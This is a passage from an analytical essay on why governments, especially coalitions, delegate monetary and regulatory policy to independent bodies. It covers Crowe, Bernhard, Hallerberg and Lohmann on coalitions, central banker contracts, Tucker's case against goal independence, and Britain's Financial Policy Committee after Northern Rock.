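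Britain is harder for Bernhard's argument to explain. Labour formed a single-party government in 1997, with a majority of 179 seats, and gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days. Backbenchers could hardly have brought the government down over monetary policy. Fernández-Albertos describes an explanation by Dellepiane-Avellaneda that doesn't depend on backbenchers being able to do so. In this account, delegation let the government silence dissent within the party over parts of its economic policy and keep powerful interest groups at a distance, which left it freer to act on other economic questions that perhaps mattered more to it. This resembles the coalition argument, but the government gains freedom over policy rather than survival in office.

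### Which issue do coalitions give away?

Coalition partners often disagree on several issues, so the theory also has to explain why they would delegate monetary policy but keep control of taxes. In another example with invented numbers, three parties each hold a third of the seats. Party A wants 0 on both taxes and interest rates. Party B agrees with A on taxes but wants 4 on interest rates. Party C agrees with A on interest rates but wants 4 on taxes. Governing is worth 6 to each member of a two-party coalition, and the two partners are equally likely to get each ministry.

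Without delegation, no two parties can govern together. A and B would each expect to lose 8 over interest rates, A and C would each lose 8 over taxes, and B and C would each lose 8 over each issue. If a body fixes interest rates at 2, A and B each lose only 4 and can form a government. A and C still can't, because each would lose 8 over taxes and another 4 over interest rates, on which they already agreed. If the body set taxes instead, A and C could govern together and B would be excluded. The choice of which issue to delegate therefore decides who governs, and a party that expects to be shut out has a reason to oppose the body even if it doesn't object to the policy the body would set.

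Hallerberg (2002), in *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions*, suggests why the issue is more likely to be interest rates. A veto player is someone whose agreement a change of policy requires, and Hallerberg considers two types, the parties in government and the regional governments of federal states. Much depends on whether voters can tell which party is manipulating the economy. When one party governs alone in a unitary state, they can, and the party has full control of the instruments. Such parties prefer a dependent central bank and a flexible exchange rate. (A fixed rate would tie their hands, because when money can move freely across borders, interest rates have to defend the currency.)

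In a multiparty government, voters find it hard to tell which party deserves credit for a boom. A party can direct a road or a farm subsidy to its own supporters, but a cut in interest rates reaches every party's supporters. Fernández-Albertos summarises the result as a division of labour in which coalition parties keep control of spending and are happy to leave monetary policy to someone else. Regional governments also want an independent central bank, because it limits the advantage that the national government gets from controlling monetary policy.

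Hallerberg's explanation applies even when coalition partners trust each other. They could agree completely about interest rates and still give up the power to set them, because it wins few votes for any one party. Both theories therefore predict that coalition governments will have more independent central banks, which makes such a finding hard to interpret. The theories differ on policies that a party can target at its own voters. Hallerberg's reasoning implies that the partners will keep control of these policies however much they quarrel, while Crowe's implies that a serious enough quarrel is a reason to delegate them.

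Coalition partners that care about different issues can also do better by dividing the ministries than by delegating. Suppose two parties are 4 apart on both taxes and interest rates, but one cares four times as much about taxes and the other four times as much about interest rates. If each takes the ministry it cares about most, it loses a quarter of 4 squared, or 4, on the other issue, and the coalition forms without an independent body. A body that split the difference on both issues would leave each party worse off, with a loss of 5. Delegation is most useful when the partners care equally about the same issue and neither can offer the other a different ministry in exchange.

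### What keeps the body in place?

Delegation helps coalition partners only if they expect it to last. The disagreement that makes them want an independent body may also protect it. While both parties are in government, neither will accept a change that moves policy towards the other's position, so a body whose policy lies between their positions is safe. If one party later wins a majority alone, coalition politics no longer stops it from moving the body's policy to its own position.

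The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied this question in postwar Germany, in work that Fernández-Albertos discusses. Germany's federal structure gave the Bundesbank a fair degree of autonomy, but its actual independence depended crucially on the number of partisan veto points, meaning the number of politically different actors who had to agree to change policy. With few veto points, the bank was easier to pressure, even though the law had not changed. Chancellor Helmut Kohl, like Schmidt before him, fought with the bank's leadership.

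Lohmann also contributed to the explanation based on parties that alternate in office. It resembles the coalition argument, except that the parties govern at different times and so cannot enforce their bargain by refusing to govern together. They keep to it only if they are patient enough to value its future benefits.

The accounts overlap a good deal, but they disagree about who is in conflict and so about where independent central banks should appear.

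| Account | Who is in conflict | What an independent bank does for them | Where to expect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowe | Members of a possible coalition | Makes a diverse coalition easier to manage | Where coalitions are diverse |
| Bernhard | Ministers, backbenchers and coalition partners | Removes a dispute in which ministers have better information | Where allies disagree and could bring the government down |
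| Hallerberg | Parties that share power; regional and national governments | Takes away a tool that coalition parties value little and regions fear | Multiparty and federal systems |
| Lohmann | Parties that hold different veto points | Survives because no single party can overrule it | Where many partisan actors must agree to a change |

The disagreement that protects the body from the coalition partners can also drive them apart. In the two-party example, they will never agree to move a policy that lies between 0 and 4, because any move would hurt one of them. A body that starts at 2 could therefore drift to 3.5, and the party that wants 4 would block every attempt to bring it back. The party that wants 0 would by then be losing 12.25 and would want to leave the government. The range of policies over which the partners cannot agree to overrule the body is thus much wider than the range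 that keeps them both in government. A careful party might insist on a review date or a narrow statute before joining.

Philip Keefer and David Stasavage tested a related claim about checks and balances in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003). They found that delegation to a central bank was more likely to make monetary policy credible where there were several veto players, and that governments there were less likely to replace the bank's governor for political reasons. The effect was larger where the veto players were further apart politically. This supports the view that political division protects a central bank once it exists, but it is weaker evidence about why politicians create one.

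### Do divided governments delegate more?

Crowe compared survey data on policy preferences with indicators of central bank independence, and reported that the results support the model's predictions. Data on preferences come closer to what the theory is about than a count of the parties in government, which is a crude measure of disagreement because two parties may want the same interest rate and members of a single party may want different ones.

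The 2006 paper adds case studies from several countries' recent past and from the United States in the nineteenth century. The American case is useful partly because the coalitions there were alliances of groups within or behind the parties, rather than parties sharing a cabinet as in Europe. It also predates modern economic advice about independent central banks, so if delegation helped hold alliances together even then, the argument doesn't depend on politicians following that advice. But researchers choose their case studies, and a few that fit are weak evidence about how often governments delegate for this reason.

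Bernhard tested his theory statistically on differences between central banks in the industrial democracies, and used it to interpret reforms and institutional choices in Germany, Britain and Italy. According to Fernández-Albertos, several researchers, including Hallerberg and Gilardi, have found that federal countries have more independent central banks. This finding, one of the more consistent in this literature, fits Lohmann's and Hallerberg's accounts better than Crowe's, because a federal state can have a single-party government with no coalition to manage.

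All of this evidence concerns which governments delegate. Showing that delegation helps them is harder, because it requires comparing how long similar coalitions last with and without an independent central bank. Even that comparison would be difficult to interpret, because partners who expect to stay together may be more willing to set up a lasting institution.

Reverse causation is a particular problem for this theory. In the two-party example, the coalition exists because the body does. If so, diverse coalitions should form more easily in countries that already have an independent central bank, and the two would appear together even if no coalition had created a bank. The surveys have a similar problem, because decades of low inflation under an independent bank may change what parties and voters want from monetary policy. Preferences measured after a reform could therefore be partly its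 result.

Studying the timing of reforms avoids some of these problems. King's doctoral thesis, *Distributional politics and central bank independence* (2001), compared Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the 1980s and 1990s. He chose them because their central banks differed in independence while key political institutions were much the same, so those institutions can't account for the differences. One of the four hypotheses he took from the literature, that governments need to signal creditworthiness to international financial markets, has little to do with coalitions. Of the four countries, New Zealand fits a theory about coalition partners least well. Its parliament passed the central bank reform in 1989 under a single-party majority government, seven years before the first election under proportional representation made coalitions normal there. Bernhard's version of the theory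 fits New Zealand better, because the Labour government of the time was badly split over economic policy.

### Selection and the inflation puzzle

The coalition model may also explain why the statistical link between independent central banks and low inflation is fragile. Crowe argues that the link is real but that comparisons between countries understate it because countries don't adopt independent central banks at random, a problem economists call endogenous selection.

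Selection can hide the effect of central bank independence on inflation. Suppose that without an independent central bank, half of all countries would have 10% inflation and the other half 6%, and that an independent bank lowers inflation by 3 percentage points everywhere. The table shows what a researcher would find by simply comparing the averages.

| Who adopts an independent bank | Average inflation with one | Average inflation without one | Apparent effect | True effect |
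|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 points | 3 points |
| 80% of high-inflation countries, 20% of the others | 6.2% | 6.8% | 0.6 points | 3 points |
| 20% of high-inflation countries, 80% of the others | 3.8% | 9.2% | 5.4 points | 3 points |

The second row matches Crowe's claim that the bias runs towards zero, which holds only if the countries with most reason to delegate would otherwise have had higher inflation. The third row, where the simple comparison exaggerates the effect, matches Posen's objection about inflation-averse countries. The two criticisms of the correlation therefore imply opposite biases, and a weak correlation alone can't show which is right.

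Crowe reports that the data confirm the bias towards zero. Economists test for this sort of bias with treatment-effects methods, which jointly estimate what leads a country to adopt an independent bank and how the bank then affects inflation. These methods work best with a variable that affects adoption but has no other influence on inflation. In a coalition theory, the diversity of political preferences is an obvious candidate, but divided governments may also run larger deficits or settle wage disputes more generously, and either could raise inflation whoever sets interest rates. If so, the corrected estimate is only partly trustworthy. Fernández-Albertos, writing after Crowe, still considered the fragility of the inflation results an unsolved problem.

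If Crowe is right about the direction, however, the coalition and commitment theories complement each other. Politicians may create the bank to keep their allies together, and the public may get lower inflation as a by-product. Delegation could then reduce time inconsistency even if nobody in government cared about it.

### Legal independence and copying

Most tests of these theories measure legal rather than actual independence. The usual alternative to reading statutes is to count how often governors leave office, but Fernández-Albertos points out that turnover depends partly on how well the bank has done. A governor who loses her job after a bout of inflation may have been forced out by political interference or may have performed poorly.

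The legal indices are also flawed, because their designers must decide in advance how much weight each provision deserves. Vivyan (2010), in *Essays on the political economy of monetary policy*, proposed replacing them with a Bayesian item-response approach, which treats each provision as an exam question and estimates from the pattern of answers how much it reveals about a bank's overall independence. The weights matter for the coalition theory because provisions protect a nervous coalition partner in different ways. A rule against dismissing the governor stops a minister from taking back control through a new governor, but a rule against lending to the government doesn't prevent this.

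For other regulators, legal independence seems to match actual independence reasonably well. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop studied appointments of agency heads in western Europe and found that legal independence was an important determinant of actual independence, although the rule of law and the number of veto players also mattered. The veto player result fits Lohmann's finding about the Bundesbank.

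The idea that coalitions create independent agencies has less support outside central banking. Fabrizio Gilardi, who compared regulators across western Europe, treated veto players as a possible substitute for delegation, because a policy that many actors must agree to change is already hard to reverse. On this view, divided systems have less need for independent regulators, which is the opposite of what the coalition theory predicts. Robert Elgie and Iain McMenamin compared commitment, political uncertainty and policy complexity as explanations for France's independent authorities, but did not include coalition management. Fernández-Albertos warns that monetary policy may divide winners from losers differently from the policies that other agencies handle. The coalition theory may therefore apply to monetary policy but only loosely to other areas.

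The theory is weakest at explaining how quickly central banks became more independent. On a standard index, average independence rose by about two standard deviations between the 1980s and the 2000s, according to figures in Fernández-Albertos. Party systems and federal constitutions change slowly. They may explain why one country's central bank was more independent than another's in 1985, but they can't easily explain why nearly all central banks became more independent over the next twenty years.

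Governments may instead have copied one another, since a network of like-minded officials and economists spread the idea of an independent central bank through Europe. But the evidence doesn't clearly favour this explanation either. Covadonga Meseguer tested whether governments had learned rationally from each other's experience. Such learning helps explain why they opened up to trade or signed agreements with the IMF, but Fernández-Albertos reports that none of the mechanisms Meseguer considered could account for the adoption of independent central banks.

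The two explanations may work together. If economists everywhere are recommending independence, a government that wants to remove a quarrel from its agenda can cite their advice, and its coalition partners can accept without admitting that they distrust each other. The economists' advice would then explain the timing, while differences between coalitions would help explain which governments delegated first and how much independence they granted.

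### Does the quarrel move to appointments?

Even with a secure statute, coalition partners may fight over who runs the body. Ioannidou and colleagues found political appointments after central bank reforms, which suggests that the party controlling appointments in a coalition could regain much of what it gave up.

In the two-party example, suppose one person runs the body and the party holding the ministry appoints her. She will want either 0 or 4, with equal probability, so each party again expects to lose 8 and the body doesn't help. If both parties must approve the appointment, they will accept only someone between about 1.55 and 2.45, and the coalition forms. A joint veto over one appointment can therefore help the partners as much as a precise mandate, as long as the appointee doesn't change her mind in office.

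A committee helps if its members compromise. In a committee of three, suppose each member is equally likely to want 0 or 4, depending on which party held the ministry when the seat came up. If the members settle on the average of their positions, the variance is 4/3 and each party expects to lose about 5.3, which is low enough for the coalition to form. If they vote, the policy is always 0 or 4 and the expected loss is still 8. Members of real committees have more moderate views, but the 5–4 vote at the Bank of England in February 2026 shows how much one appointment can matter. A coalition partner who is worried about the ministry should therefore care about how the committee's seats are filled and how it reaches decisions.

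## Should an independent body choose its own goals?

Coalition partners fight over appointments because the people they appoint may decide what a policy is for, as well as how to carry it out. Many economists think an insulated body should not choose its own goals, partly because of incentives and partly because voters did not choose its members. People who disagree tend to worry more about politicians, since a minister who can rewrite the goal can take back most of the power the government delegated.

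### Why leave the goal to politicians?

A central bank that faces a burst of inflation has to decide how quickly to bring it down, and a quicker fall usually means more lost jobs. Debelle and Fischer, using estimates by the economist Laurence Ball, report that West Germany lost output worth 21.2% of GDP in the disinflation of 1981–1986, while inflation fell by about 6 percentage points. In 1980–1984 the United States lost 16.2% while inflation fell by almost 9 points. West Germany lost about twice as much of its GDP per point, although the Bundesbank had a better reputation for fighting inflation, which should have reduced the loss. Industrial countries with more independent central banks also tended to lose more output in recessions.

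Debelle and Fischer concluded that elected politicians should decide how much of this pain is worth bearing, and that a central bank that answers to nobody is likely to become too conservative. Their evidence is weaker than their argument, because they looked across countries for a trade-off between stable inflation and stable output and, as they admitted, did not find one. They believed in it because of theory and the comparison between Germany and the United States. Still, their argument for leaving the decision to politicians requires only a short-run trade-off between inflation and jobs, which they thought every central bank believed in.

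They also tested whether a written goal helps. Across 17 industrial countries, a legal requirement to pursue monetary stability was associated with inflation about 2 percentage points lower, but the standard error was about 1.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. A finer measure of how firmly the law committed the bank to stable prices had no significant link with inflation. Even a strong result wouldn't settle whether a bank should choose its own goals, because a bank with price stability in its statute can still decide what the phrase means, as the ECB does.

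Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, gave another reason not to let a central banker choose her own objective. By the logic that led Rogoff to recommend a conservative banker, that banker would herself gain from a successor who cares even less about output. In the earlier inflation example, the best banker for the government put a weight of about 0.14 on output. She would want a successor with a weight of about 0.05, who would want one with about 0.02, and so on towards zero. A banker who can choose her own objective therefore ends up ignoring output, however much the public cares about it.

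This result depends on the banker sharing the government's temptation to push output above its normal level. A banker without that temptation has no reason to constrain herself and would keep the weight she started with.

### Paying a central banker for low inflation

If the government does set the goal, it still has to make the banker pursue it. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the government as an employer and looked for the pay that would lead a banker to choose the best policy. The answer ties her reward to inflation. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, write the contract as:

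t(π) = a − 2αkπ

Here t is the banker's reward, a is a fixed payment, and α is how much output rises when inflation is one point higher than people expected. As before, π is inflation and k is the extra output the government wants. Apart from her pay, the banker cares about the same things as the public.

The contract works because each extra point of surprise inflation tempts the banker by the same amount, whatever shock has hit the economy, so a constant penalty per point can cancel the temptation exactly. The penalty is λk, or 2 units of loss per point with the numbers in the inflation example (λ = 0.5 and k = 4, in a model that scales the loss slightly differently). Average inflation falls to zero and the banker still cushions shocks as much as the government would, a combination no conservative banker could deliver.

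Walsh stressed that a contract based only on inflation is best only if the banker shares the public's preferences. If the government offers the same penalty to a banker whose weight on output is 0.1, prices fall by an average of 1.6% a year, and she also cushions shocks less. The government therefore has to know the banker's preferences when it writes the contract.

Economists have also disagreed about how the cost of paying the central banker affects the best penalty. Candel-Sánchez and Campoy-Miñarro argued in 2004 that a government that cares about this cost would choose a penalty a third smaller, which would leave a third of the excess inflation in place. Chortareas and Miller reply that this ignores whether the banker would accept the contract, and that the original penalty is best again once the government has to offer one she would willingly take. They add that a banker who takes a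 bad contract for the prestige of the job has no reason to respond to its penalties. That may describe many real central bankers, who probably care more about their reputations than about any bonus.

In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson showed that a government can also get the same result without performance pay, by giving the bank an inflation target below the rate the government wants. In the example, a bank with a target of −2% would deliver zero inflation on average. This holds only if a shock to output doesn't carry over into later years.

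New Zealand came closest to using such a contract. Its government and central bank agreed on a target of 0–2% inflation, and the governor could be dismissed for missing it. Walsh reports that in 1995 the bank was forecasting inflation above 3%, but argued that its estimate of "underlying" inflation would peak at 1.9%. Preventing a bank from choosing its own goal doesn't help much if it can still choose how to measure whether it has met that goal.

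Debelle and Fischer concede that these theories "are not equipped to deal with a fuzzy mandate", and conclude that central banks should not have goal independence. In other words, if the models can't show a benefit from vagueness, there probably isn't one. This seems too quick, because the models assume that someone can write down what society wants, so they are little help in deciding what to do when nobody can.

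### Tucker's test

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, makes a much broader case against letting insulated bodies choose their goals. He argues that expertise alone never justifies insulation, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister. The better reason, in his view, is that the government needs to make a promise people will believe. But most of government faces that problem, so he adds further conditions. The public must have broadly settled what it wants, and the body must not make big choices about who gets what, as tax and social security policy do.

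Tucker mainly wants the legislature to set a clear objective, after public debate, that outsiders can monitor. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker 2020) calls this "a rule for the objective". An order to keep inflation at a stated percentage would meet this requirement, but an order to maintain "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term" would not. Tucker also wants the body to publish the principles by which it uses its discretion, and each of its members to have one vote.

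Tucker has several reasons for this. A vague promise hardly constrains anyone. A precise objective leaves politicians less to gain from choosing who runs the body, which fits the finding by Ioannidou and colleagues that bond markets reacted more to the choice of governor where there was no inflation target. Officials also need a motive to keep the promise. Tucker thinks that motive is the esteem of the public and their peers, who can't admire officials for doing their job unless they can tell whether it was done.

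The other reason concerns the legislators. Tucker thinks the body should answer to them for how it uses its powers, and they should answer to voters for creating it. He expects legislators could explain to a voter why low inflation is good, but doubts they could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate" that most formulas for setting interest rates depend on.

Many existing agencies would fail the test. American competition law is so vague that judges switched from one school of economic thought to another without any elected politician choosing the change. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, gives the example of an agency that has to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability all at once. Congress had left the agency to resolve the conflict between these goals.

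Tucker asks for an objective that outsiders can monitor, and he asks for the legislature to set it. The ECB meets only the first condition, because it chose its own 2% target. Since that target is a public commitment that anyone can check, Tucker's complaint about vague promises doesn't apply to the ECB, but he can still object that unelected officials chose the number.

Courts are a harder case for Tucker, because judges have more job security than most regulators and apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. He answers that judges make law slowly, case by case, and cannot consult the public as a regulator can. This explains why we might not want judges to regulate banks, but it may not explain why a regulator who gives reasons, follows precedent and consults the public needs a numerical target when a judge doesn't.

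Financial stability has no good measure, and Tucker says that nobody has proposed a monitorable objective for managing booms and busts in credit. He would instead ask the central bank to keep the financial system resilient, meaning that banks can provide their core services under stress, and have politicians approve how much resilience they want. Brookings' *A veteran central banker's advice to Congress and the Fed* reports the same advice and adds that Congress should then stay out of the details. Resilience is a better goal than "stability", but someone still has to decide how severe a crisis to test banks against, and a regulator who chooses a milder one can report more resilience without any bank becoming safer.

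Tucker would have elected politicians keep any task that fails his test, even if they are strongly tempted to break their promises on it. He accepts this because he thinks legitimacy holds a system of government together when policy fails. Someone who thinks a broken promise would do serious harm could reasonably give more weight to preventing it.

### A more permissive democratic view

Jens van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, shares Tucker's worry but does not accept his test. He argues that central bankers already choose goals, because most of their mandates are vague or list several aims without ranking them. The Bank of England made a political choice after the 2016 Brexit vote, even though the government had given it a numerical inflation target. It expected inflation to rise above that target but decided not to raise interest rates, on the grounds that doing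 so would eliminate 250,000 jobs.

Van 't Klooster thinks an elected government may delegate such choices if it can justify doing so by showing that better policy makes up for the control it loses. He rejects the view that unelected officials should never make them. He attributes that view to the economist Paul Samuelson, who told Congress in 1964 that a truly independent central bank had no place in American life. Applied consistently, it would also rule out independent competition authorities and prevent voters who want an independent central bank from having one.

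He argues that this justification no longer works for central banks. By the end of 2018 the ECB had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds, which pushed up the price of assets that mostly belong to the rich. Some of the money went to bonds of firms such as Ryanair and the luxury group LVMH. Central bankers have also tended to come from narrow backgrounds. Among board members at 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, 47% had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy.

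Tucker would probably agree with much of this, but van 't Klooster's argument also counts against narrow goals. A central banker who worries about inequality can still act on that worry, but she has to present it as a concern about price stability, because that is all her mandate lets her discuss. Van 't Klooster would let governments add goals and say how to weigh them, take more part in decisions, or recruit people with wider expertise. He thinks a government could even give a body a vague goal, if it could defend this to voters.

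### The case for a trustee

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone offered a reason to go further. In 2001 he distinguished delegation that saves a government time and effort from delegation that makes its promises believable. To save effort, the government wants an agent who does what it would have done itself. Such an agent can't make its promises more believable, because nobody will trust her more than the government she obeys. Majone therefore compared a body created for credibility to a trustee, who holds power for someone else's benefit and doesn't take orders from the person who gave it to her.

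Suppose a father puts money in trust for his daughter's education. The trustee decides whether a year abroad counts as education, and the father can't take the money back just because he disagrees. A court can remove the trustee for stealing or neglect, but not for preferring one good school to another. So the trustee is accountable for her conduct rather than for meeting a numerical target. But she can't spend the money on anything other than education. Majone's model likewise supports a body that decides what its objective means, which is the weaker sense of goal independence, but not one that chooses its own purpose.

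In *Strong Goal Independence and Inflation Targets* (2007), Ernst Baltensperger, Andreas Fischer and Thomas Jordan argued that central banks should choose their own goals. Fischer and Jordan worked at the Swiss National Bank, which sets its own definition of price stability as inflation below 2%, so they were defending their employer's arrangement. Switzerland has had very low inflation for decades, but that record is open to the same doubts as Germany's.

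Baltensperger (2019), reviewing Tucker's book, identified the need for credible commitment as its key condition for delegating. If commitment is the reason to delegate, it may seem odd to leave the goal with the people whose promises nobody believes. Suppose the bank delivers zero inflation unless the government changes the goal. Each year there is a 25% chance that the government does this after people have agreed their wages, and then chooses whatever inflation suits it. People will expect inflation of about 0.36%. Even in years when the government leaves the goal alone, output is about 0.36% below normal, because wages rose in anticipation of inflation that never came.

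The government could keep control of the goal and still avoid this problem. In this example the harm comes from changing the goal after wages are set, so a rule that any change takes effect only after long notice would remove it. Walsh points out that requiring a large majority, or just a public announcement, can make a change difficult enough to discourage it. Debelle notes that inflation in Britain was above target for a long period between 2010 and 2012, yet the government did not raise the target, and people went on expecting low inflation. This is only one case, but it shows that a goal can last even when a minister controls it.

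The coalition argument is similar. If one partner's minister can reset the goal, the partners will quarrel over it again, but a statute that both must agree to amend would prevent that. The body has to decide what the goal means only if the partners can't agree on precise wording. Vague wording may suit them at first, because each can tell its voters that it won, but one will be disappointed when the body starts to interpret the text.

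### When performance is hard to measure

The argument for a numerical goal has so far assumed that the number captures most of what people care about. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what can go wrong when it doesn't, using the example of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes the employee put less effort into the rest, so the best reward may be small or zero.

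A bonus for easily measured work can make staff work more and still leave the public less safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a food agency's staff inspect restaurants, which is easy to count, and look for new hazards, which is hard to judge. The benefit to the public is the square root of the product of the days spent on each task. Without a bonus, the staff split 100 days evenly and produce a benefit of 50. With a small bonus for inspections, they work 110 days, 80 on inspections and 30 on hazards, and the benefit is about 49. With a large bonus, they work 120 days, 110 of them on inspections, and the benefit falls to about 33.

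Walsh drew a similar lesson from Holmström and Milgrom's later work, that we should expect weak rewards and limits on what a body may do when it has several objectives. Tucker wants a central bank with several missions to have a separate committee for each, with most members sitting on only one, because officials otherwise favour whichever mission is most visible. His example is the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan. Separate committees help only if every mission has its own measure.

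Few regulators receive bonuses, so reputation may matter more. In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole studied officials who work hard because they want others to think them talented. Observers judge talent from results, but they can't fully separate it from luck. In a simple version, observers are as unsure about an official's talent as about her luck on any one task, and the burden of effort is half its square. An official with one task puts in effort of 1/2. With two tasks that call on the same talent, her total effort falls to 1/3, and with four it falls to 1/5, because each result changes observers' opinion of her less. A vague mission makes this worse, since observers may not know which task she was trying to do.

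I think these two results fit together fairly well, even though one is a reason not to reward what we can measure and the other is a reason to avoid vagueness. A government can give a body a narrow, clearly described job without strongly rewarding the one part that happens to produce statistics.

Measurement can also fail because outsiders don't know what conditions the body faced. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, study contracts when nobody can verify some of the shocks to the economy. The best contract then resembles an inflation target, with a penalty that grows with the size of the miss, and it no longer produces the ideal policy. The penalty should be milder where the shocks the bank should cushion are larger. They also distinguish the mandate from the contract, which sets out in advance how the government will hold the bank to account.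 That might involve only public criticism after an outside review.

Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe asked in 2005 how much freedom a central bank should have if it knows things about the economy that nobody else can check. They found that the best rule is a simple cap on inflation, below which the bank can do as it likes. The cap should be looser when the bank's private information matters more and tighter when its temptation to inflate is stronger. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

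A one-period example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose the right inflation rate is equally likely to be anywhere in some range around 2%, only the bank knows the rate, and the bank always wants inflation somewhat higher than that.

| Range of the right rate | How much more the bank wants | Best cap | How often the cap stops the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 0.25 points | 2.75% | 25% of the time |
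| 1% to 3% | 0.5 points | 2.5% | Half the time |
| 1% to 3% | 1 point or more | 2% | Always |
| 0% to 4% | 0.5 points | 3.5% | 25% of the time |

This is probably the most useful of these results for a body without a fixed target, because the government only has to forbid outcomes that are too far in the direction of the temptation, not name the right one. But the government still needs an outcome it can measure, which in this case is inflation. Where the outcome can't be measured, a government might limit conduct instead. For example, it could let a dam regulator tighten safety rules freely but require a vote in parliament to loosen them. Such a limit helps only if lawmakers know which way the regulator is likely to err, because the dam rule would make an already overcautious regulator worse.

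### Do vague goals make agencies worse?

The best-known evidence on vague goals comes from two studies of 115 US federal agencies that Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey published in 2005. They distinguished four kinds of ambiguity: how hard an agency's mission statement is to read, how much room the law leaves when the agency turns it into rules, how far its performance indicators rely on subjective judgement or counts of work done instead of results, and how many goals it has without clear priorities. They compared these with employees' ratings of their agency's management, customer service, productivity and quality of work.

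Agencies with more discretion in turning law into rules, fewer results-based indicators and more goals generally got lower ratings. The readability of the mission statement seems to have mattered less. This gives Tucker some support, and the pattern appears with several measures of ambiguity.

Chun and Rainey's evidence has limits. Employees rated their own agencies, and staff who can't point to clear results may undervalue good work. Agencies with difficult jobs are also likely to have both vaguer goals and more frustrated staff, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of vagueness by comparing agencies. Most importantly, Chun and Rainey studied how clear the goals were, not who had the power to interpret them, and most of the agencies were not insulated from politicians in Tucker's sense. A vague goal may be just as bad for performance when a minister interprets it as when the agency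 does.

### When is each side right?

Politicians should set both the goal and its numerical target when a measure covers most of what the public cares about and someone outside the body produces that measure. The main remaining decision is how much of one good thing to give up for another, and officials have no special claim to make it. If ministers might keep changing the target, lawmakers can make changes slow and public. I see little case for letting the body set the target here unless the legislature is too divided or unreliable to set one.

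The case for a trustee is stronger when no measure covers the whole job, ministers have a strong motive to reinterpret the goal, and outsiders can still see what the body does, such as refusing licences. The public should already roughly agree on the purpose, because a body has far more legitimacy to work out what "safe" requires than to decide whether safety matters more than jobs. The body should also say in advance how it will interpret its mandate, so that the public and coalition partners can predict what they are agreeing to.

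If outsiders can't judge either the results or the conduct, Tucker is right to refuse insulation, because nobody could tell a faithful trustee from a careless one and independence would protect both. An expert body could still publish its advice and leave the decision to ministers, but the government would have to give up any promise it had hoped to make by delegating.

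## How have regulators worked under mandates without a number?

Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, but a country may go decades without a banking crisis or a reactor accident. Bank and nuclear regulators have therefore worked under open standards, such as "financial stability" and "adequate protection". In Britain and the United States they eventually chose their own numbers, which makes them goal independent in the weaker sense.

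### Why financial stability is hard to measure

A financial regulator can be failing for ten years before a crisis reveals it, and if no crisis comes, the regulator can't easily tell whether the banks were safe or lucky. *Towards an operational framework for financial stability* (Borio and Drehmann, 2009) described the available measurements as "fuzzy" in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

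The usual measures of risk can also mislead. Suppose a bank has lent £160,000 against a house worth £200,000, or 80% of its price. If a boom lifts the price to £250,000, the loan falls to 64% of the price and looks safer, although the borrower owes just as much. If the price then drops to £150,000, the house is worth less than the loan. Defaults are also rare in a boom, so banks report good profits and lend more. Borio and Drehmann called this the paradox of financial instability, because the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable.

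They particularly warned against relying on stress tests, which estimate what banks would lose in an imagined recession, because these can give policymakers a false sense of security. In August 2008, for example, IMF staff reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

Borio and Drehmann still thought that regulators could do a good deal to restrain the financial system's tendency to amplify booms. They wanted policy to rely as far as possible on automatic rules, so that officials would have less to measure in real time. Spain had tried something like this from 2000, when it made banks set money aside by formula in good years. Its banks built up a cushion but still needed a European rescue in 2012, so a formula works only if someone sets the required cushion high enough.

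### What went wrong before 2008

From 1997 Britain split responsibility for financial stability between three authorities. The Financial Services Authority supervised individual firms, the Bank of England watched the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for public money. The Bank could publish warnings, but it had few tools to act on them.

The mortgage lender Northern Rock failed in 2007 even though it seemed to have more than enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In June the supervisor had let it use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, and it raised its dividend because of the apparent surplus. But it was vulnerable because it depended on short-term borrowing in financial markets. When those markets froze that summer, it could not replace the money, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings.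 Inflation stayed close to target for most of this period, so the central bank could not see the problem in its one stable metric.

### The Financial Policy Committee

Parliament responded in 2012 by creating the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). Its job is to help the Bank meet its financial stability objective, mainly by finding and reducing risks to the system as a whole. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy. By law, it may not take action that it believes would do significant lasting damage to the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth. Parliament therefore left the committee to judge both how much stability is enough and when pursuing it would do too much damage.

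It has less freedom over its means than over its goal. It gets most of its binding powers through Treasury orders that Parliament must approve. It can also make recommendations, and other regulators must either follow them or explain why they won't. Debelle and Fischer recommended nearly the reverse of this arrangement for monetary policy.

The Chancellor influences the Financial Policy Committee's goal through recommendations in an annual letter, which the committee must by law answer (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Response to HM Treasury's Remit and Recommendations*, 2024). The committee can decline a recommendation if it gives reasons.

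The tone of the letters can change quickly. In November 2024 Chancellor Rachel Reeves called stability the bedrock of growth in HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2024). A year later, in the Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), she wrote that the UK must "regulate for risk and for growth". The committee welcomed her recommendations and replied that British banks remained well capitalised, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *BoE response to HMT's remit and recommendations for 2025/26*.

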